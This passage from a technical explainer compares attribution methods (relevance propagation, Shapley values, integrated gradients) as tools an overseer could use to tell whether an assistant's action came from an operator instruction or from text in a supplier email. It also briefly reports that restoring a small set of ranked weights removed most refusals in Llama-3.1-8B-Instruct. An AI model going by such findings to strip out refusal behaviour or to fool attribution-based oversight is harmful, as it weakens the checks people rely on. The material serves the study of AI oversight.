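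Sensitivity to an instruction's words also doesn't show that the model followed the instruction. A gradient could be large merely because the wording affected the model's confidence, so an overseer still needs a test that changes the instruction's meaning.

Attribution scores can also get the direction of an effect wrong. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested this by removing the input with the largest score and checking whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the score's sign implied. Across nine attribution methods and six tasks, using models that are now old, most of the methods often got the direction wrong. Raw attention weights did worst because they are always positive, so they can't show that a text counts against an output. Multiplying the weights by their gradients helped a great deal.

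Mistaking the direction of an instruction's influence could badly mislead an overseer. Suppose the operator has written "never forward attachments" and the assistant forwards one anyway. The instruction might score highly because it strongly influenced the model, even though it made forwarding less likely. Someone who read the score as support would wrongly conclude that the instruction had caused the assistant to forward the attachment.

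### Passing the output score backward

Relevance propagation, usually called LRP for layer-wise relevance propagation, was an attempt to account for the whole output score instead of its rate of change. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for networks that classify images. It starts with the score to be explained, for example a logit of 8, and works backward from the last layer to the first. At each layer it divides the score among the values that produced it, and these shares are called relevance. The guiding principle is conservation, which requires the relevance at every layer to add up to the same total:

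sum over inputs = sum over layer 1 = … = sum over the last layer = output score

Most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, where dividing the relevance is straightforward. Let zᵢⱼ be the amount that input i contributes to unit j, meaning the input's value multiplied by its weight. The epsilon rule gives each input a share of the unit's relevance Rⱼ in proportion to that contribution:

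share of input i = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) × Rⱼ

where zⱼ is the sum of all the contributions to unit j, and ε is a very small number with the same sign as that sum. An input's relevance is the total of its shares from all the units it feeds.

Suppose a unit receives contributions of 3, 2 and −1, which add up to 4, and has a relevance of 8. If we ignore ε, its inputs receive relevances of 6, 4 and −2. The ε is included for units whose contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions were 5.00 and −4.99, a relevance of 1 would become 500 for one input and −499 for the other. Adding ε to the denominator limits the size of these values, but some relevance is lost.

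In a network made only of weighted sums, an input's relevance would equal its leave-one-out score exactly, provided that removing the input means setting its value to zero. This is the main reason to hope that relevance could substitute for removal while taking less computation. Real networks also contain other operations, and each needs its own rule. Relevance usually passes unchanged through an activation function, which applies a nonlinear transformation to a single value. For normalisation, Ali and colleagues treat the amount of rescaling as a constant.

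Some of the relevance never reaches the input tokens. Networks add constants, called biases, to many of their sums, and these biases absorb part of the relevance. Arras and colleagues point out that the token scores add up exactly to the logit only if all the biases are zero. Softmax has a similar effect, because it produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero.

A word's position also receives relevance. A transformer needs separate information about word order, and *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) found that existing relevance methods had left this information out. The paper proves that when a model adds position information to the embeddings, ignoring its relevance breaks conservation. Its method assigns relevance to positions as well as words, and it outperformed earlier methods on text and images. In some cases the relevance of positions alone did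 better than the standard methods. Some of the effect of an operator's instruction may likewise come from its position at the start of the context, which a score for its words alone would miss.

### Two treatments of attention

Attention is harder to divide up, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. When the model processes a token, it gives each available token a weight and adds up their values, which carry the information they pass on:

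output of attention = A₁V₁ + A₂V₂ + …

The A's are the attention weights and the V's are the values. The model computes each weight by comparing a query from the current token with a key from the other token and then applying softmax.

Ali and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed and send all the relevance to the values, a method known as CP-LRP. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead gives half of each product's relevance to the weight and half to the value. The weight's half then goes back through softmax, by a rule equivalent to gradient-times-input, and is split equally between the query and the key. If a weight of 0.8 multiplies a value of 5 and the product has a relevance of 4, CP-LRP gives all 4 to the value, while AttnLRP gives 2 to the value and 2 to the weight.

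The difference matters when one text supplies information and another determines whether the model uses it. For example, an email might contain two addresses, and the operator might instruct the model to use the one marked "accounts". The address has to come from the email. The instruction may work mostly by changing which address the model attends to, and CP-LRP assigns no relevance to influence that passes only through the attention weights. It might therefore assign nearly all the relevance to the email, even though the operator chose which address to use and had authorised the email to supply it.

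Researchers often compute relevance as a modified form of gradient-times-input. They run the network normally but treat certain quantities as constants when computing the gradients. RelP does this with the attention weights, so it handles attention as CP-LRP does. AttnLRP instead halves the gradients of products. Arras and colleagues show that both ways of propagating relevance can be written as modified gradient-times-input. Relevance scores are therefore also gradients, but of a simplified version of the network, and how well they describe the real one depends on what the simplification leaves out.

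### One function, several sets of scores

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an awkward consequence of splitting products equally. Its example is the function x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, whose output is then 24.

One network could multiply the first two numbers and then multiply the result by the third. Working backward, relevance propagation splits the output of 24 into 12 for x₃ and 12 for the product x₁x₂, then splits the product's 12 into 6 and 6. The scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 6, 6 and 12. Another network could multiply the last two numbers first. Then x₁ gets 12 and the product x₂x₃ gets 12, so the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The two networks give the same output for every input, but the scores of x₁ and x₃ are swapped.

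Leave-one-out gives 24 for every input in both networks, because setting any input to zero makes the product zero. Gradient-times-input also gives 24 each time. Relevance propagation thus fails implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions.

Relevance propagation couldn't have matched leave-one-out here, because three scores of 24 add up to 72 and conservation requires a total of 24. When several inputs are each necessary, a method can report the full effect of removing each one or divide the output among them, but it can't do both with the same scores. The real objection is that the division depends on the order of multiplication.

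The invoice formula has the same problem. We can pass the probability of 0.95 backward as the output score, splitting products of texts equally and giving constants their share. When the formula is written as a sum, its four terms contribute 0.05, 0.85, 0.85 and −0.80. The last term is a product of both texts, so each gets −0.40. O and E therefore each get 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45, and the constant gets the remaining 0.05.

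But we could also write the formula as

f(o, e) = 0.05 + 0.85o + e(0.85 − 0.80o)

This gives the same probability for every combination of texts. The term with the bracket is now only 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05. Half of that, 0.025, goes to E. The other half goes to the bracket, where the epsilon rule sends 0.425 to the constant and −0.40 to O. O still has 0.45 in total, but E has 0.025. Taking o outside the bracket instead swaps the totals for O and E.

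| How the formula is written | Relevance of O | Relevance of E | Relevance of constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 + 0.85o + 0.85e − 0.80oe | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 + 0.85o + e(0.85 − 0.80o) | 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.475 |
| 0.05 + 0.85e + o(0.85 − 0.80e) | 0.025 | 0.45 | 0.475 |

An overseer could conclude that the operator's instruction and the email contributed equally, that the instruction contributed 18 times as much as the email, or that the email contributed 18 times as much as the instruction, even though the assistant behaves the same way in each case.

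CP-LRP's treatment of attention gives yet another answer. The middle formula resembles attention if we treat e as a value and the bracket as its weight, which is 0.85 when the operator's instruction is absent and 0.05 when it is present. Holding the bracket fixed, as CP-LRP does with attention weights, gives O a score of 0.85 and E a score of 0.05. O's score includes all of the instruction's own term but leaves out its effect on the email's weight.

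The last column of the table also shows that the relevance of the constants does not measure the contribution of the model's trained dispositions, even though the constants come from training. With neither text present, the probability of sending the invoice is 0.05 in all three rows. The constants receive 0.05 in the first row but 0.475 in the other two.

How a network computes its output can matter as well as the output itself. For example, two assistants could behave identically while only one of them used the email. Someone might therefore defend relevance propagation on the grounds that a deployed model does its calculations in one definite order. But regrouping a multiplication doesn't change the process in the way that using or ignoring the email does. Some transformers leave out softmax so that engineers can choose which attention products to compute first, and their choice shouldn't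 change our view of why the assistant sent the invoice.

You et al. tested this case by training a small network without softmax to recognise handwritten digits, then computing its attention in both orders with the same weights. Leave-one-out scores were identical in the two versions, as were integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other. Their correlation with leave-one-out was about 0.07 in one version and −0.07 in the other. Integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so a method can be independent of the implementation and still disagree with removal. The experiment doesn't measure how large the problem is in ordinary transformers, where the order can't simply be swapped because softmax is applied between the two multiplications.

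### Agreement with removal in a real model

For a more realistic test, the same researchers used BERT, an older 12-layer transformer, trained to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They tested it on single sentences from the SST dataset and long reviews from the IMDB dataset. They masked one token at a time to get leave-one-out scores, then measured how closely each attribution method's scores correlated with these.

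They also ran deletion tests, a common way to rank attribution methods. They deleted more and more of the text, starting with either the parts a method scored highest or the parts it scored lowest. If the scores are good, the prediction should break down quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so a larger gap is better. Gap sizes can only be compared within a dataset.

| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion gap |
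|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On single sentences (SST), CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights fixed, gave relevance scores much closer to leave-one-out than AttnLRP did, but AttnLRP did slightly better in the deletion test. On long reviews (IMDB), the two methods had almost the same correlation with leave-one-out, and CP-LRP did better in the deletion test. The researchers say CP-LRP generally does worse than AttnLRP in such tests, which fits their results on SST but not on IMDB.

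They suggest two reasons why passing relevance through softmax might cause errors. When the scores entering softmax are all equal, the model spreads its attention evenly by default, and AttnLRP may credit every token for this even if none of them matters. When the scores are large but similar, the gradient at that point can fail to reflect the much bigger effect of removing a token.

To locate the errors, they switched individual layers of BERT from AttnLRP's rule to CP-LRP's. On SST, changing only the tenth layer raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, the largest gain from any single layer. Changing the last six layers raised it to 0.55, slightly better than changing all twelve. They conclude that the softmax rule causes most of its errors in the middle and later layers. On the long reviews, which fit this pattern less well, changing the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25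 to 0.20, and the best result, 0.30, came from changing roughly the first seven to nine.

The last row of the table, which matters more for interpreting the experiment, shows that leave-one-out did much worse than both relevance methods in the deletion test on long reviews. This may be partly because the deletion test on IMDB removed blocks of 16 tokens, while the leave-one-out scores came from single tokens. Redundancy probably contributes too. If a review praises a film in ten places, leave-one-out gives all ten low scores, and a method that still ranks them highly will do better once the test has deleted most of them.

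Disagreement with leave-one-out is therefore not always a fault. In the invoice example, a score of 0.45 for each text would better reflect what either can do than leave-one-out's 0.05. But the relevance rules produce 0.45 only when the formula happens to be written in a suitable way, so we would need some other reason to trust them.

### Finding the parts of a network that matter

Some of that reason comes from research on models' internals. Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on larger networks, including LLaMA 2 and Mixtral 8x7B, and found that its scores reflected the models' behaviour more faithfully than the alternatives' scores did. Arora and colleagues report that other work published in 2026 found RelP effective at identifying individual neurons that affect a model's output on a variety of tasks.

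*Matryoshka Attribution* compares attribution methods on a benchmark with 12 combinations of task and model, the largest model being Llama-3.1-8B. Each task has pairs of prompts that call for different answers. An attribution method ranks the model's components, which here are its attention heads and the blocks that process each token separately. The researchers keep the highest-ranked components unchanged and replace the values of all the others with values from the contrasting prompt. They then measure how strongly the model still prefers the original answer. They repeat this while keeping different numbers of components and average the results into a score. A random ranking scores about 0.25.

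| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |
| GIM | 1.31 |
| Integrated gradients (10 steps) | 1.30 |
| RelP | 0.72 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.46 |

Scores can exceed 1 because removing the components that make the original answer less likely can leave a set that favors that answer more strongly than the whole model does.

AttnLRP's result is good evidence that relevance can identify components that affect the output, since the test intervenes on the network instead of relying on another attribution method. Its rules did much better than plain gradient-times-input with similar compute. On average, they also did better than intervening on one component at a time, which is leave-one-out applied inside the network. As with the long film reviews, scores from keeping or removing whole sets seem to depend on something that single removals miss.

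In BERT, holding the attention weights fixed agreed better with leave-one-out, but here AttnLRP scored almost twice as high as RelP, which holds them fixed. The gap was especially large on a task in which a sentence mentions two people and the model has to choose which name comes next. RelP scored 0.25 on this task in two of the smaller models, no better than chance, while AttnLRP scored 1.40 and 1.35. The task probably depends heavily on choosing where to attend, which RelP's scores leave out. The two methods scored about the same on Llama's three multiple-choice tasks.

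One test of this explanation is to let gradients flow through the attention weights again. This raised RelP's score on the names task from 0.25 to 1.41 in GPT-2, as we would expect. But it made no difference in Qwen, and in Llama it lowered the score from 1.11 to 0.41. How attention is treated affects the score, but neither choice is best for every model.

The order of the methods also depends on how success is measured. On another score, which gives more weight to very small sets of components, Arora and colleagues found integrated gradients slightly ahead of AttnLRP, at 0.47 against 0.43. On the original measure, gradient-times-input came close to AttnLRP for single neurons in Llama, rather than whole blocks. An overseer who reads that a relevance method "works" therefore needs to know which components it ranked and how the ranking was checked.

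Matryoshka attribution, the best-performing method in the comparison, learns its scores by trial. At each step it picks a random number of components to keep, mostly replaces the values of the rest, and adjusts the scores so that the kept components preserve the output better. Its first adjustment is closely related to gradient-times-input. When the researchers used the same procedure but prevented the scores from influencing later choices, the average fell from 2.06 to 1.33, almost exactly AttnLRP's average. Most of the advantage over the other gradient-based methods therefore came from learning which components work well together, which a single backward pass cannot do.

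The researchers also applied the method to a model's weights, which can reveal trained dispositions that attributions over text leave out. They looked for the training changes that make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. Restoring the 1 percent of weights that Matryoshka attribution ranked highest to their earlier values removed most refusals, while the score on a test of instruction following fell only from 74.7 to 71.7. When they chose the 1 percent with a method based on averaged gradients, refusals also fell sharply, but the instruction-following score dropped to 47.5. This method selected weights that mattered for refusal without separating them from weights that mattered for following instructions in general.

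These results are about parts of a network and are usually averaged over many similar prompts, whereas an overseer investigating one action wants to know which passages in one context mattered. A method could be good at finding the attention heads that a task requires and still misjudge how much an operator's instruction and an email containing the same request each contributed to the action.

Relevance scores are more useful for deciding what to test. An agent's history may contain several hundred passages, far too many to remove in every combination, but one backward pass can rank them all. The overseer can then remove and rewrite the highest-ranked passages in combination and base the conclusion on those results. The ranking doesn't have to divide the credit correctly for this purpose, as long as the important passages come near the top. They may not, because the line in the supplier's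 email can score 0.45 or 0.025 depending on how the calculation is arranged. It is therefore worth also testing every passage that contains an instruction about the action, whatever its score.

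## What do the axioms behind Shapley values and integrated gradients guarantee?

Relevance propagation gives the two texts in the invoice example 0.45 each if we write the formula one way, but 0.45 and 0.025 if we write it another. We need some reason to prefer one division to the others. One approach is to state axioms, which are requirements that any sensible set of scores should meet, and then look for methods that meet them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, took this approach because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty attribution method from a misbehaving model or a side effect of altering the input.

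Shapley values and integrated gradients are the best-known methods of this kind, and both give each text 0.45 however we write the formula. Their axioms constrain how the scores add up and compare with each other. The axioms guarantee much less about what the assistant would have done under different instructions, which is what an overseer usually wants to know.

### Averaging over every order

Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are texts and the earnings are the probability of an action. We add the texts to the context one at a time and record how much each one raises the probability. A text's Shapley value is the average of its increases over all possible orders.

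Let v(S) be the probability of the action when the context contains only the texts in the set S. With n texts, the Shapley value of text i is

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of texts in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those texts come before text i.

The two texts in the invoice example can be added in only two orders. If the operator's instruction (O) comes first, it raises the probability of sending the invoice from 0.05 to 0.90, and the email line (E) then adds only 0.05. If E comes first, it adds 0.85 and O adds 0.05. Each text therefore scores (0.85 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.45. The scores add up to 0.90, the full rise from 0.05 to 0.95, whereas the leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.10.

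### What the axioms require

In the table below, f is the function that turns inputs into an output score, x is the actual input, and x′ is the baseline, the input that x is compared with. In the Shapley calculation above, the baseline is the context with both texts deleted.

| Axiom | Requirement | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, or efficiency | The scores add up to the change from the baseline | φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′) |
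| Symmetry | Interchangeable parts with equal values get equal scores | If swapping i and j never changes f, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then φᵢ = φⱼ |
| Null player | A part that never affects the output scores zero | If f never varies with xᵢ, then φᵢ = 0 |
| Linearity | Scores for a weighted sum of functions are the weighted sum of their scores | φᵢ(af + bg) = aφᵢ(f) + bφᵢ(g) |
| Sensitivity | If only one part differs from the baseline and the output changes, that part gets a non-zero score | If x and x′ differ only in part i and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then φᵢ ≠ 0 |
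| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same scores | If f(z) = g(z) for every input z, then φᵢ(f) = φᵢ(g) |

Linearity is useful when an overseer groups actions. If the assistant can send the invoice to finance or to legal but not to both, a text's score for "sends it to one of the two" is the sum of its scores for each. Plain gradients fail sensitivity because they can be zero once an effect has saturated. Relevance propagation fails implementation invariance, as the rewritten invoice formulas show.

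The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies completeness, symmetry, null player and linearity for every possible v. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) places it in a larger family of methods, each of which averages a part's contributions with its own weights. These methods all satisfy linearity and null player, but not necessarily completeness or symmetry. Leave-one-out belongs to this family and puts all the weight on the case where every other text is present.

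An overseer might want to give some orders more weight than others. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) studies methods that differ only in the probability they assign to each order. If we counted only the order in which the operator's instruction comes first, O would score 0.85 and E 0.05, and the total would still be 0.90. Of the four axioms, only symmetry rules this out. But the scores would reflect our view that the operator has priority, so they couldn't be evidence that the model gave the operator priority.

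### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to avoid the saturation problem. Their method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The variable t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

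For the invoice formula, f(o, e) = 0.05 + 0.85o + 0.85e − 0.80oe, the path sets o and e both equal to t. The gradient for o is then 0.85 − 0.80t, and its average between 0 and 1 is 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45. The calculation for e is the same.

The two methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂). Both numbers are 0 at the baseline, and the input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assign the whole rise to x₁ because it is the smaller number all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number one half because, when the numbers are changed one at a time, the output rises only at the second change, whichever number that is. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

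Shapley values and integrated gradients agree about the invoice because the formula we chose behaves simply between its endpoints. Suppose instead that the model barely responds to the operator's instruction until the instruction is almost fully present. We can represent this by replacing o with o³ in the formula. Since 0³ = 0 and 1³ = 1, the assistant behaves as before in all four real contexts, and the Shapley values stay at 0.45. But integrated gradients now give O 0.25 and E 0.65. The difference comes entirely from inputs in which texts are partly present, which no operator or supplier can write. An overseer interested in how the assistant responds to real texts therefore has a reason to prefer Shapley values when there are few enough texts.

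### The baseline fixes the question

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change from a baseline, so they depend on which baseline is chosen. If the baseline already contains the operator's instruction, the probability starts at 0.90 instead of 0.05. E then receives 0.05, and O receives nothing because the instruction is the same in the baseline and the actual context. These scores measure how much the email raised the probability when the assistant already had the operator's instruction. If an overseer read them as an explanation of why the assistant sent the invoice, the operator's instruction would seem irrelevant.

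We can also use a baseline in which both texts are present but name the legal department instead of finance. The probabilities from the earlier swap test then give Shapley values of 0.89 for O and 0.05 for E, which show that the invoice's destination followed the operator's instruction. The empty baseline couldn't show this because the two texts were interchangeable with that baseline, so symmetry forced their scores to be equal.

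| Baseline | Change to explain | Score of O | Score of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither text | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| O present, E absent | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Both texts name legal | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.05 |

For language models, integrated gradients also need a baseline made of embeddings. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest zeros for text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that ordinary next-token models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The model it studies was trained on text in which mask tokens often replaced words, so the mask is a more meaningful baseline. The points between the mask's embedding and a word's embedding still don't correspond to any text. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which tried a path from zero embeddings, concludes that integrated gradients perform poorly for large language models because the path leaves the range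 of inputs the models were trained on.

Averaging over many baselines makes the scores depend less on any one of them. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several methods that do this, including one that draws its baselines from the training data. Averaging makes sense if an overseer has no particular comparison in mind, but averaging the three rows above would give scores that don't correspond to any of the three questions.

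To compute Shapley values, we also have to decide what the model receives when a part is missing. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that the common choices give very different results, and that the uniqueness theorem can't settle which to use. One approach averages the output over recorded cases that match the input on the parts still present, rather than altering the input. In the paper's example, the output is y² and never uses x. The actual input is x = 5 and y = 5, while nearly all the recorded cases have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2. The output is 25, which is about 22.5 above the average, and x receives half of that difference because knowing that x is 5 reveals that y is 5 too. An overseer who relies on logs of similar contexts can make the same mistake and give credit to a part of the context that the model never used.

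Shapley values also depend on which model output they are calculated for. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) found that Shapley values for a model's probability, its log-odds and its final decision can differ in which feature they rank as most important, and even in the sign of a score. Suppose a text raises the probability of an action from 0.001 to 0.02 when it appears alone, but lowers it from 0.60 to 0.50 when another text is present. Its Shapley value is −0.04 on the probability scale and +1.3 on the log-odds scale. Log-odds give much more weight to changes in small probabilities, so an overseer who worries about rare but serious actions might prefer them.

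### How far the axioms single out one method

Shapley's uniqueness result holds once we have chosen v. The corresponding claims for integrated gradients needed correction. Sundararajan and colleagues considered path methods, which add up gradients along any path from the baseline to the input. They claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, null player and implementation invariance, and that integrated gradients are the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. They noted that if averaging over several paths is allowed, other methods also satisfy these axioms, including Shapley values. Adding the texts in a given order follows a path that changes one input at a time.

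Their first claim relied on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project, where greater demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that these conditions don't hold for neural networks, where increasing an input can lower the output. Their counterexample computes scores along a path that doubles back on itself. This method satisfies all four axioms, but it can give an input a negative score even when increasing that input never lowers the output. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which forbids such scores. The methods that satisfy the repaired set of axioms are averages over paths that never double back. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both qualify, so these axioms give no reason to choose one over the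 other.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found a counterexample to the second claim. If f = x₁x₂ and both inputs go from 0 to 1, the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it. A straight path makes these areas equal, as symmetry requires. But symmetry applies only when the inputs have the same baseline value and the same actual value, so a method can use a straight path in those cases and curves in all others without breaking the axiom. Lerma and Lucas saw no practical reason to use such curves. They also showed that the original proof of completeness must also assume that the network has a gradient at almost every point on the path.

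Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then found four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfy:

- Among methods that use a single path that never doubles back, it is the only one that satisfies symmetry and gives the same scores after a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius.
- Among all methods with a baseline, it is the only one that satisfies completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, the condition on units, and proportionality. Proportionality applies when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, and it requires scores in proportion to the inputs.
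- It is also the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, null player and symmetric monotonicity. The last of these requires that if one input's gradient is always at least as large as another's, even in a different function, its score per unit of change is at least as large too. Networks with sharp corners need an adapted version of this condition.
- Finally, it is the only method that divides products of powers in proportion to the exponents and gives scores that converge when polynomials approximate a smooth function ever more closely.

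For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients give x₁ a share of 100/101, while Shapley values give each input one half. If x₁ and x₂ record whether two instructions are present, as 1 or 0, then x₁¹⁰⁰ equals x₁ and there is no reason to give the first instruction more credit, although the hundred factors of x₁ may seem to justify it.

The other conditions are also hard to justify for prompts. Proportionality makes sense for investors who all contribute money, but the numbers in an embedding aren't amounts of a single thing. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the condition seems more natural for investors than in machine learning. They think it "unlikely that there is a single best attribution method", and suggest using the extra axioms to decide where integrated gradients are suitable.

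### When outputs are sampled

The Shapley formula assumes that each set of texts has one fixed value, which isn't true when outputs are sampled. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) worked out which axioms still hold for four ways of computing the scores. The first runs the model again each time a value is used in the formula. The second caches each result and reuses it. The third uses a sliding window, varying only a few neighbouring texts at a time and keeping all the others. The fourth, which they call counterfactual, is leave-one-out.

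| Variant | Completeness | Symmetry | Null player | Model runs for 20 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | no | yes | yes | about 21 million |
| Cached | yes | yes | yes | about 1 million |
| Sliding window of 3 | no | no | yes | up to 144 with stored results |
| Counterfactual | no | yes | yes | 21 |

Completeness fails with fresh samples because the formula adds most values once and subtracts them once, and two separate samples of the same value may differ. Reusing a stored value makes the two terms cancel. Taking more samples reduces the discrepancy but doesn't remove it.

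The other two axioms hold only in a weak sense. Naudot and colleagues describe them as "if observed, then guaranteed" properties. For example, if adding a text never changes any measured value, the text scores zero. But some sampled responses will often differ by chance when a text is added, even if the text has no effect on the probabilities. The text will then usually get a non-zero score without violating the axiom.

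Caching satisfies every axiom in the table but can still give a badly misleading answer. Suppose an overseer runs each of the four invoice contexts once, recording 1 if the assistant sends the invoice to finance and 0 otherwise. The assistant might happen to withhold the invoice when given neither text or O alone, but send it when given E alone or both. O then scores 0 and E scores 1. This happens about 8 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.95), and the opposite result is equally likely. To avoid this, the overseer can run each context many times and store the average.

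The sliding window has a different weakness, which matters for assistants that read long histories. A system prompt comes at the start of the context, and an email may come much later. If the two never fall inside the same window, the method tests each one only with the other present. In the invoice example, each text would then score 0.05, as in leave-one-out.

In a small experiment, Naudot and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini to name a likely disease from 4 to 10 symptoms. They scored each symptom by how similar the model's answers remained to its original one. The cached scores agreed most consistently with the fresh-sample scores, while how well the leave-one-out scores agreed varied a lot with the number of symptoms. The fresh-sample scores were themselves noisy, so they are an imperfect standard.

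Other methods that use Shapley's name depart further from the formula. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) samples subsets of a prompt and measures how closely each response resembles the original response. It scores each token by the average similarity with the token present minus the average with it absent. When every subset is included, this difference equals the Shapley value for two texts, but generally not for more. For example, if an action requires three texts together, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a difference of 1/4. TokenSHAP rescales its scores at the end, but Shapley's uniqueness theorem still doesn't apply to them.

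### What the scores can't tell us

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that when the output depends on only one part of the input, completeness and null player fix that part's score as the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline. The paper also proves that, with linearity added, the scores for a nearly linear model must be close to gradient-times-input. The bound on the difference grows with the number of inputs and with how sharply the function curves, so it is too loose to be of much use for a language model with a long prompt. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness and null player too restrictive and propose keeping only linearity.

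When a score depends only on the outputs at two endpoints, models that behave differently at other inputs can get the same score. Suppose an operator's instruction sets a spending limit of £100, and the baseline is a limit of £0. The assistant makes a certain purchase with probability 0.60 under the actual limit and 0.10 under the baseline, so the limit scores 0.50. In one model, the probability rises steadily as the limit rises. In another, it climbs to 0.90 at £50 and then falls, passing through 0.60 at £100. The limit scores 0.50 in both models, but raising it slightly would make the purchase more likely in the first and less likely in the second.

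Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this idea into a general theorem. It concerns someone who uses an attribution score to decide between two hypotheses about how the output changes as one input varies near its actual value. The theorem has three conditions:

- The attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity.
- The baseline gives some weight to values outside the range in question.
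- The possible models include ones that behave in either way inside the range and follow simple piecewise linear functions outside it, which neural networks of moderate size can do.

Under these conditions, no way of using the score to choose between the two hypotheses is reliably better than guessing. Let p be the worst-case probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and q the worst-case probability of accepting the second when it is true. The theorem states that p + q ≤ 1, and a coin toss achieves p + q = 1. The proof changes the function outside the range to produce any score we like, while leaving it unchanged inside the range.

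The theorem assumes inputs that vary continuously, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the same proof works for discrete inputs with enough possible values. Texts that are only present or absent don't have enough values, but completeness causes a similar problem for them. Here are three models that an overseer might be dealing with:

| How the texts work | Neither | O only | E only | Both | Shapley value of each |
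|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Their effects add up | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Both are needed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

If the operator had never written the instruction, the assistant would have sent the invoice with probability 0.90 in the first model, 0.50 in the second and 0.05 in the third. The Shapley values are the same in all three models, even though calculating them required all four probabilities, because averaging removes the information the overseer needed. Theories of actual causation do distinguish these patterns.

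Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that attribution scores usually mislead. They also studied average behavior. For a simple family of randomly chosen curves, the score had the opposite sign to the slope at the actual input more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and used attribution scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Shapley-based scores and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The networks were small, and none were language models.

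### Testing the question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' reply to their own result is to state the question precisely and run the model on the inputs it concerns. They prove that this works when the output can't change too abruptly. Suppose an input affects the output by at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ, and the output never changes faster than a rate L. The effect must then be visible over some minimum share of the range, so randomly chosen test values will eventually find it. With n test values, the probability of detecting it is at least

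1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε / (Lδ) is 0.2, testing ten values detects the effect with probability 0.89. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several inputs vary together. In one example, detecting a small effect among ten pixels with over 90 percent reliability takes roughly 20,000 runs.

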